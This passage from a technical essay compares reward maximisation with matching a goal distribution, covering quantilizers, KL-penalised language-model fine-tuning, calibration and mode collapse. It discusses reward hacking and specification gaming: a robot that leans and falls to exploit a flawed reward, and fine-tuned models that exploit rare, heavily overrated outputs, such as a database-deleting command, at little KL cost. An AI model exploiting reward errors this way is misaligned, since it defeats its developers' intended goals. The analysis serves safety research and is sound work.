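The drone will also accept losses for the sake of variety. Suppose the goal assigns probability 0.49 to each door and 0.02 to dropping the parcel in a pond. Delivering to the front door every time has a divergence of 0.71. An unreliable route with a 45% chance of reaching each door and a 10% chance of the pond has a divergence of only 0.08, so the drone prefers it. It would still prefer such a route if the chance of the pond were as high as 34%, provided the two doors remained equally likely.

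### Splitting one outcome into two

Now suppose someone splits "front door" into two outcomes, "front door, left of the mat" and "front door, right of the mat". Nobody cares about the difference, so all three outcomes have the same utility and the exponential formula gives each a probability of 1/3. The front door's total probability has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody's preferences have changed. A maximiser would still be indifferent between the doors.

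Splitting bad outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose the temperature is 1 and losing the parcel has a utility 7 lower than delivering it to either door. If the designer lists "parcel lost" as a single outcome, it gets a probability of 0.05%. If the designer instead lists 1,000 places where the drone might lose the parcel, each with that same utility, their combined probability is 31%, so the drone fails more often because the list of failures is more thorough.

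The remedy is to start from a base distribution m and make the goal proportional to m(x) × exp(u(x)/T). Splitting an outcome then divides its base probability among the variants, and their total stays the same. But the base distribution now partly determines what the agent pursues, and the designer cannot derive m from the utilities.

### Catastrophes in the goal distribution

An agent that matches its goal distribution perfectly causes a catastrophe with exactly the probability that the distribution assigns to it. If the goal distribution gives a probability of 0.001 to dropping a parcel on a motorway, a fleet of drones making 10,000 deliveries a day will drop an average of ten parcels a day on motorways, even if every drone could easily avoid it. A maximiser with the same goal distribution would always deliver to a door.

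A defender could reply that the agent has little to gain from the catastrophe. If it never drops a parcel on the motorway, the divergence is only 0.001 nats, so almost any other consideration would outweigh it. The designer can also lower the catastrophe's probability, as long as it stays above zero. A probability of about one in a billion requires a utility roughly 21T below that of a good outcome. Lowering the probability works for catastrophes the designer has thought of and scored correctly.

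Millidge argues that many other catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have low entropy, so the entropy bonus discourages them. But the bonus measures how uncertain the outcome is, not how good or varied the resulting world is. If the outcomes specify the position of every brick, the bonus favours a collapsed building over an intact one, because its bricks can lie in far more arrangements.

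### Errors and doubts about the goal

The case for matching is stronger when the goal contains small errors. Suppose an agent has 1,001 plans. A thousand are harmless and score 10, and one is harmful but scores 11 by mistake. A maximiser always chooses the harmful plan, while a matching agent at a temperature of 1 chooses it 0.27% of the time.

If the mistaken score is 14, the matching agent chooses the harmful plan 5% of the time, and if it is 20, 96% of the time. The chance reaches 50% when the error is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Matching therefore protects against small overestimates but not large ones, and the expected harm is not proportional to the error.

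Millidge's second reason, room for uncertainty, depends on where the designer puts the uncertainty. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely to be right.

| Action | Utility if the first is right | Utility if the second is right | Probability if the designer averages the goal distributions | Probability if the designer averages the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.44 | under 0.001 |
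| B | −10 | 10 | 0.44 | under 0.001 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.12 | over 0.999 |

An agent that matches the averaged distributions takes a terrible action 44% of the time, whichever utility function is right. Averaging the utilities first, instead of the distributions, leads to the safe compromise, C, but an ordinary maximiser of average utility would also choose C. So averaging the utilities provides the protection, and matching a distribution is unnecessary.

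*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to get varied behaviour without a target distribution. The agent gives several answers, and its score is the reward of the best one under a randomly drawn reward function. Variety is useful because a second answer may succeed if the first fails. Suppose two reward functions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each accepts a different answer. An agent that draws two answers independently does best by giving the first answer 60% of the time.

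### Randomising against the worst case

Defenders of randomisation can also argue that the independence axiom is wrong for an agent that doesn't trust its utility function. Suppose a thief is watching one of the two doors, and the drone doesn't know which. In the worst case, always using the same door loses every parcel, while tossing a coin for each parcel loses only half on average.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* develops this idea for agents that consider many possible utility functions and prepare for the worst one. A single action can look bad because one of those functions drops sharply there, so randomising over several actions spreads the risk. The post leaves open which set of utility functions would make an agent follow the exponential formula, though a commenter mentions that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has a worst-case interpretation.

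The definition of entropy supplies one answer. Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, so a matching agent's objective, expected utility plus T times the entropy, equals

the minimum over q of E_p[u(x) + T ln(1/q(x))]

where q can be any distribution. It is as if an opponent saw the agent's plan p and then chose the least favourable utility function of the form u(x) + T ln(1/q(x)). The opponent's best choice is q = p, which gives the smallest bonuses to the outcomes that the agent makes most likely.

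If the opponent treated n outcomes equally, each would get a bonus of T ln n, where T is the temperature. The opponent can reduce an outcome's bonus by at most this amount. With 1,001 plans and a temperature of 1, the limit is 6.9. The matching agent also became more likely than not to choose the harmful plan when the error reached 6.9. Rosas and colleagues describe a broader duality of this kind, in which a cautious way of handling uncertainty becomes a penalty or bonus added to the reward.

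The preference for a coin toss can therefore be a form of caution. However, the errors it guards against depend on the temperature and the number of outcomes the designer lists, which have little to do with the errors the utility function is likely to contain.

*We can do better than argmax* offers a more practical defence, based on dividing effort between projects. It argues that always backing the top option leads to too little exploration, and to costly switching when two options are nearly tied. Dividing a budget by the exponential formula avoids abrupt switches because the shares change gradually. But this defence depends on being able to back several projects at once, and a drone with one parcel can deliver to only one door.

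### Covering every good outcome or settling on one

So far the divergence has been KL(p‖g), with the actual distribution p first. This is called reverse KL, and KL(g‖p) is called forward KL. The order matters when the agent cannot match its goal distribution g exactly.

Suppose a fragile roof lies between the two doors. The goal assigns a probability of 0.49 to each door and 0.02 to the roof, and wind makes the drone's landings imprecise.

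| Plan | Front / roof / back | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at the front door | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.58 |
| Aim between the doors | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Toss a coin, then aim at one door | 0.455 / 0.09 / 0.455 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

If the drone can't choose between the doors at random, reverse KL favours aiming at the front door. It settles on one good outcome because it heavily penalises landing where the goal distribution assigns little probability. Forward KL favours aiming between the doors, which covers both good outcomes but hits the roof 40% of the time. Reverse KL is therefore usually safer when the outcomes between good ones are harmful. Hafner and colleagues and Millidge and colleagues both use it.

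The last row helps explain an apparent disagreement about language models. *Distribution Matching Prevents Mode Collapse in Training Reasoning Models* describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, which means it tends to concentrate on one peak. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) describes FlowRL, an algorithm that minimises reverse KL, as encouraging a model to cover many good answers. Both descriptions can be right, because forward and reverse KL have the same best solution if the model can represent the whole target. If it can't, minimising reverse KL may miss some of the good answers.

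*GFlowRL* (2026) also trains language models to sample answers in proportion to their exponentiated reward. The aim is variety, because ordinary reward maximisation tends to concentrate on a single kind of answer. This is a reason to use matching for problem-solving, but it does not show that matching is safer when the reward is wrong.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also randomises, but it limits harm more directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the designer supplies a trusted distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of D.

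Restricting D to its top fraction and rescaling it to sum to 1 multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If Q is the resulting distribution, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution is human behaviour, and people cause a certain disaster once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 10,000.

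The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, and the bound holds however wrong the scores are. With a uniform D over the 1,001 plans, the same quantilizer chooses the harmful plan 1% of the time, whether that plan's mistaken score is 11, 20 or a million. Splitting an action into variants doesn't change its total chance of being chosen either, because the variants divide the action's probability in D between them. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this limit.

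The guarantee depends on D, and it can weaken over many decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular combination of actions ten billion times as likely as D does. This matters when steps that are harmless individually are dangerous in combination. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each decision, the expected harm is still at most 10 times what it would be under D.

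Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The harms of such actions may normally balance their benefits, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms without keeping all the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides the true goal into a measured part and a hidden part, and assumes that human demonstrations do reasonably well on the hidden part. If the hidden part can make an action much worse than it looks but not much better, quantilizing offers the best guarantee. If it can make an action either worse or better without limit, only copying the demonstrations offers any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers the second case more realistic for a fully general, autonomous agent, since its actions can have complex long-term effects.

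Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward. Trained with a standard learning algorithm, the robot leaned and fell over. Quantilizers beat the reward maximisers on all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation.

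Making q smaller can make the true outcome worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses an agent that selects from an ever smaller top fraction of actions, ranked by a measured score. If extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme true values, the agent increasingly selects actions whose scores are inflated by error, and the true value of its choices can fall.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason to limit optimisation. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But an agent with suitably limited capabilities can still do better with the same reward than with none. One way to limit the agent is to keep its choices close to a base distribution.

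*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (Taylor, posting as jessicata, 2016) shows how this approach relates to quantilizers. Suppose an agent maximises its score minus γ times a measure of how far its distribution P is from a base distribution Q. If the measure is KL(P‖Q), the best P is proportional to Q(x) × exp(score/γ). If the measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), the best P is a quantilizer. The second measure limits how much more likely the agent can make any single action. KL divergence limits only the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)), so an action that is rare under Q can become many times more likely.

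## KL-regularised fine-tuning of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and therefore to every possible text. Developers first train a base model to predict existing text. Its answers to questions resemble text in its training documents, so they can be helpful, rude or false. Developers then fine-tune the model to give the answers they want.

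In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its scores serve as the reward. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often supply the reward instead. With either kind of reward, developers can add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Fine-tuning then means matching a goal distribution defined partly by the base model.

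### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability of answer x under the base model, p(x) its probability under the fine-tuned model, and r(x) its reward. Training looks for the p that maximises

E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p‖p₀)

where β is a positive number that sets how much reward the model must gain to justify moving a given distance from the base model. Writing out both terms and combining them gives

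−β Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)) )

The weights p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) need not sum to 1. If Z is their sum, dividing by it gives the distribution

g(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(p‖g). Training can't change Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p = g, so g is the optimum. It is the exponential formula again, with β as the temperature and the base model as the base distribution.

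Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards 0, 1 and 3.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| Reward alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

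The base model gives the best answer 1% of the time, so fine-tuning with β = 1 raises this to only 15%. With β = 0.5, the same rewards raise it to 72%.

Two rounds of training at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.5 if the second round uses the first round's result as its base model. Developers who update the base model this way between rounds therefore loosen the penalty, even if they never change β.

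### Does reward alone ruin a language model?

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from the last row of the table, where there is no penalty. The best possible model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. The paper calls this distribution collapse. It is the optimum even with a perfect reward and sufficient exploration. The paper cites earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward made models less fluent and more repetitive.

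Their explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the model as a rule for choosing the best action, whereas a language model is supposed to represent a range of texts. They add that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degeneration, while methods that only minimise a divergence work well. They conclude that the usual method succeeds because of the divergence.

Some alignment researchers find this unconvincing. If someone asks for the safe dose of a medicine, the model should give the best answer every time. If someone wants ten different story ideas, developers could reward a set of ideas for being different from one another, rather than hope that staying close to web text produces the right kind of variety. On this view, the penalty is useful for keeping training stable, but developers should aim in the long term for a reward that captures what people want.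 The case for a single best action is even stronger for a model that operates tools or carries out a plan.

Defenders of the penalty answer that such a reward may never exist. People may be unable to judge reliably whether a complex answer is true, and the base model contains a lot of human knowledge that the reward model lacks. If web text is already roughly acceptable, the reward only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text. This is a good reason to stay close to the base model when the reward is unreliable, but it doesn't justify valuing randomness for its own sake.

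### What the reward is evidence of

The optimum has the form of Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the probability of the evidence given each answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuning as updating the base model on the assumption that its output is optimal, which is control as inference applied to text.

The reading is literally correct in one case. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a judge would call an answer polite, and this probability is 0.1 for the first answer and 1 for the other two. At β = 1, the optimum gives the three answers probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, which are the base model's probabilities conditional on the judge calling the answer polite.

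At β = 0.5 the optimum is 0.08, 0.83 and 0.09. Halving β squares each answer's probability of being called polite, as if two independent judges had both called it polite. In ordinary inference, the strength of evidence depends on how it arose, but here the developer sets that strength by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

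Reward models trained on comparisons usually treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance. At β = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by these preference odds. In *Lecture 10*, a course lecture on language model training, Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed β in one current open-source training library. With rewards on this scale, fine-tuning at that β would multiply by the preference odds twenty times instead of once.

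Either way, the reward is evidence of what raters approve of, and only indirectly of what is true or good. Raters also disagree with each other and with researchers. Among three studies cited by Korbak and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time in two, and raters agreed with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time in two.

The updated distribution describes which answers the model should give. It is not a better forecast of anything, because no one has observed that the model's answer is good. Even so, a model trained this way to act in the world does not learn to expect good luck, because the reward can change only the model's own choices, as under the corrected rule in control as inference.

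### Values in three places

The fine-tuned model's goal depends on the base model, the reward and β together, so it can't be inferred from the reward alone. The third answer has the highest reward, but at β = 1 the goal distribution makes the first answer more than four times as likely as the third. The base model usually comes from a large collection of documents, the reward from a group of paid raters, and β from an engineer's decision about training.

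For two answers x and y, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the relationship as

ln(g(x)/g(y)) = ln(p₀(x)/p₀(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

The formula gives the exact β at which two answers become equally likely. In the example, the third answer overtakes the first when β falls below 3/ln 90, or about 0.67. A developer who lowers β from 0.7 to 0.6 to speed up training therefore changes which answer the model gives most often, even though the reward stays the same.

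In some systems, the final β was set automatically. Lambert explains that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence. A controller raised β when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had not moved far enough. The goal distribution therefore changed during training, and its final form depended on the target divergence rather than on how much better one answer was than another.

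The base model also limits the effect of the reward. If p₀(x) is zero, g(x) is zero, whatever the reward. Language models normally give every text some probability, but a tiny probability has a similar effect. If the base model gave the third answer a probability of one in a billion, β would have to fall below 0.15 before that answer became more probable than the first. The model would also need about a billion attempts to produce the answer once, and until it did, training could not reward it.

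The same property makes it hard to rule out any answer completely. If a harmful answer has a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of −10, and every other answer has a reward of 0, the optimum at β = 1 still produces the harmful answer about once in two million attempts. A developer can exclude it completely by filtering the base model's answers, which sets the probability of every rejected answer to zero and rescales the rest. Korbak and colleagues give a ban on curse words as an example.

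Using a base model solves the problem of an outcome gaining probability when it is split into several. The base model divides an answer's probability among wordings such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so extra wordings with the same reward do not add to the answer's total.

Developers who keep both models can also recover the reward, apart from an added constant, as β ln(p(x)/p₀(x)). At β = 0.5, the third answer's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.72 and the first's has fallen from 0.90 to 0.16. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 6, and multiplying by β gives the correct difference in reward of 3. This makes the change in values easier to inspect than the values themselves, but only for answers someone thinks to check and only if training came close to the optimum.

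### Belief and approval in the same probabilities

Suppose a base model gives "the drug is safe" a probability of 0.70 and "the drug is unsafe" 0.30, and these numbers reflect the evidence in its training data. Raters like reassuring answers, so the first answer gets one more unit of reward than the second. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, fine-tuning raises its probability to 0.95. Another model might give the same 0.95 because the evidence for safety is strong and the raters have no preference. The two models can't be told apart from their output probabilities alone, just as an agent's credences can't be separated from its values by looking only at its choices.

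If developers later train the model on new documents, they change the same probabilities again. Badly written medical advice could shift both the model's predictions and its tendency to give good advice, because the model has no separate table for each. This is the failure the second requirement describes, in which evidence shifts values and values distort beliefs. A fine-tuned network may still represent the evidence about the drug internally, but that evidence can't be read from its output probabilities alone.

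This can happen without biased raters. Suppose that on many questions a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B a probability of 0.30. A is correct on 70% of the questions and B on the rest, but the model can't tell which are which. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.992. The model's accuracy when it samples an answer rises from 58% to nearly 70%, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. But someone who reads 0.992 as the model's confidence in A would expect it to be wrong on less than 1% of the questions, when it is wrong on about 30%.

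### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured the probability each model assigned to each option, grouped the probabilities into ten ranges, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a score of zero means perfect calibration.

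| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. The fine-tuned models were tested in the usual chat format, which accounts for about 0.03 of the average increase of 0.16. Asking the models to state their confidence did not remove the gap between base and fine-tuned versions.

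The format also affects how confident a model is in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. The evidence for the answer was the same in both cases, so this difference can't be part of a credence about the question. Presenting the answer as the user's improves calibration without retraining.

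These comparisons cover all of fine-tuning, which usually includes imitation of example answers as well as training on reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two by comparing three models from the same lineage: a base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version also trained by direct preference optimisation, a method derived from the KL-regularised optimum. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was much worse.

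Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its cross-entropy. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its cross-entropy. They also assume, with only partial proofs, that pre-training finds such improvements when they are easy to learn. Training on reward provides no similar pressure towards calibration, as the example with answers A and B shows.

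Their experiments support the account. In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, they sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones, while fine-tuned models were often overconfident. But base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. So reward is not the only cause of miscalibration, and a base model's probabilities are not always reliable credences.

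The choice of reward can make things worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A designer could change this by deducting points for wrong answers.

Another remedy uses the base model. *BaseCal* (2026) describes an earlier method that rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities to match the base model's, and proposes recovering calibrated confidence from the fine-tuned model's internal activations. Using the base model for confidence and the fine-tuned model for answers partly restores the separation between forecast and goal that fine-tuning removed.

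### Why the answers become less varied

Models trained with the KL penalty still lose variety, although the penalty was meant to prevent collapse. Researchers disagree about why, partly because they mean different things by collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives nonzero probability to every answer that the base model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is a weak guarantee, because that probability can be tiny. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model, but one has 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better answer is about 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum, so in practice the other will never be sampled.

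GX-Chen and colleagues therefore blame the goal distribution. When rewards are unequal and β is small, this distribution concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. When rewards are equal, the second term of their formula vanishes, so correct answers keep the proportions they had under the base model. For example, a correct answer that was one-fifteenth as likely as another stays that way at any β.

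They tested this by training a small language model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum preserves the base model's ratio between the two numbers. This explains why training did not make 2 more common, but not why 2 disappeared, unless the base model hardly ever wrote it. Something in the training process probably contributed to its disappearance.

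Their remedy sets a reward threshold and raises the reward of each improbable answer above it until all the answers above the threshold have equal probability in the goal distribution. In the same test, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. But the method treats every answer above the threshold as equally good and removes the base model's influence on which of them the fine-tuned model gives. An unusual answer that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold becomes as likely as a good one.

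By contrast, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, consider the goal a good one and attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, which lets a model ignore some of the correct answers. They define the goal explicitly as the base model's distribution with every answer that fails an automatic check removed and the proportions of the rest kept. With rewards of 0 and 1, the KL-regularised optimum approaches this distribution as β approaches zero.

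Kruszewski and colleagues experimented with a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A standard reinforcement learning method made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. But given about sixteen attempts, the original model was just as likely to succeed at least once, because its attempts were more varied. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof sixteen times. They then trained models with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. The models trained near the forward end solved the most problems within 256 attempts, while those trained near the reverse end did best on the first attempt.

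The standard method in that comparison had no KL penalty (β = 0). If all correct proofs earn the same reward, any mixture of them is then optimal, including producing the same proof every time, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety. A version with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) preserved more variety. The experiment is therefore better evidence for including a KL penalty than for the claim that reverse KL causes the loss of variety.

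When correct answers earn equal rewards, both groups describe the same optimum, in which rare correct answers stay rare. Kruszewski and colleagues count this as preserving the base model's variety, while GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure to cover the good answers. The base model's proportions are worth keeping if they carry useful information. They may in ordinary prose, where common phrasing is easier to read, but a mathematician looking for a new proof has little reason to favour familiar ones.

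Two other proposals change different parts of the formula. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that a model trained without a penalty produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the three-answer example, the proportions would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the reward and reshapes the base distribution, which improved both first-attempt and multiple-attempt results on mathematics problems. It does not simply remove the penalty, on the grounds that models may then exploit flaws in the reward.

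### Choosing the goal and the divergence separately

According to Korbak and colleagues, one advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of which distribution the model should match from the choice of how to approximate it. Developers can then look separately for failures caused by a badly chosen distribution and failures caused by a bad approximation.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this separation in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. It accepts any goal distribution whose probabilities developers can compute up to a constant factor, and any of a large family of divergences. They tried four divergences on thirteen tasks, such as including a particular word, keeping summaries factual and writing code that compiles, and none was best on every task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric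 and never infinite, often gave the best balance between satisfying the goal and preserving variety. On many tasks, training on it even produced a lower forward KL than training on forward KL did, so how easy a divergence is to optimise matters as well as where its optimum lies. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the later work on Lean proofs applied the same method to one with 7 billion.

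A probability distribution can express some developers' goals that a reward or utility function over single answers cannot. For example, a developer might want half of a model's biographies to be about women. This preference concerns proportions, so no individual biography satisfies or violates it. A goal distribution can represent it directly, as the distribution closest to the base model in which half of the biographies are about women.

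Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL penalty changes the goal itself. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for average reward minus β KL(p₀‖p). In the three-answer example at β = 1, this optimum gives the answers probabilities of about 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66, compared with 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 for the usual order. They also cite evidence that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have estimated this reversed penalty when its designers intended the usual one. Developers could therefore specify the reward, base model and β correctly and still train towards a different optimum from the one they calculated.

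### Training without the penalty

Many developers have stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports that several recent recipes for training models to use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty to a base model. In one of Lambert's projects, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out. Developers now worry more about the model drifting from the slightly older copy that generated its training samples, which can make training unstable.

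The claim that reward alone ruins a language model holds at the mathematical optimum, but it is weaker in practice. Training usually stops long before reaching the optimum, and rewards from automatic checkers are harder to exploit than those from reward models. A model that learns from its own samples also tends to stay near its starting point. Lambert describes research which found that, of the many ways to succeed at a new task, reinforcement learning favours those that diverge little from the original model. The size of the divergence also predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities.

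The base model still shapes what systems trained without a KL penalty do, but no formula gives the size of its influence. The result also depends on the samples the model happened to produce, the size of each training step and when developers stopped training. A penalty at least lets developers write down the distribution they are aiming for.

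## When a KL penalty fails to contain a wrong reward

Developers also use the KL penalty to protect against mistakes in the reward. A reward model learns from answers like those of the base model, so its scores are most reliable for such answers. The penalty is meant to keep the fine-tuned model's answers similar to them.

The protection is weak against errors that are rare but very large. Suppose the base model gives a certain nonsense answer once in a million attempts. The reward model mistakenly scores this answer 1,000 and scores the others close to zero. Raising the probability of the nonsense answer to 1% adds 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the base model is only

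0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The answer has become 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence includes only the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the 1% of attempts in which the answer appears. At β = 10, the penalty is 0.8 and the gain is 10. The optimal policy at this β gives the nonsense answer almost every time.

To keep the answer's probability below 1%, β would have to exceed about 108. But a penalty that strong would also block useful learning. If one ordinary answer deserved 3 more units of reward than another, fine-tuning would raise its odds relative to the other by only 3%.

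### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed rewards. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some model has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base model below the limit.

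The proof picks a threshold t and scales up every answer with a reward above t until their combined probability is c/t. These answers each earn more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average. If F(t) is the base model's probability of exceeding t, the divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / F(t) )

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the average reward by about 10 or more for one heavy tail and one light tail.

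| How the model gains the reward | Heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³ | Light tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards above 1,000, once in 100 attempts | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Rewards above a million, once in 100,000 attempts | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

A heavy tail also means the optimum from the previous section does not exist. The sum of p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) is infinite at every β, so there is no goal distribution to match.

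Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus error. If true utility is light-tailed, a model that barely diverges from the base model can gain almost no true utility. But if the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward of such a model can still grow without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

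The theorem shows that the benefit can vanish, not that a disaster follows, so the name overstates the result. A model this close to the base model nearly always behaves like it. The danger is greater if the overrated output is harmful in itself, such as a command that deletes a database, because making that output 10,000 times as common barely increases the penalty.

Training may also find other models that score well. Kwa and colleagues think the problem is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. More extreme errors then raise the reward without increasing the divergence, so the model can gain reward by giving up quality in the rest of its answers.

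### When the penalty works

The result is much better if true utility and error are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is also unbounded, lowering β raises its average without limit. High scores are partly due to high true utility in this case, so pursuing them raises true utility too.

Whether the reward model's errors are independent of quality matters as much as the tails. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. It scores all other answers exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come from mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores brings the average quality back to 0.

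Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward, so exploiting it would not be worthwhile.

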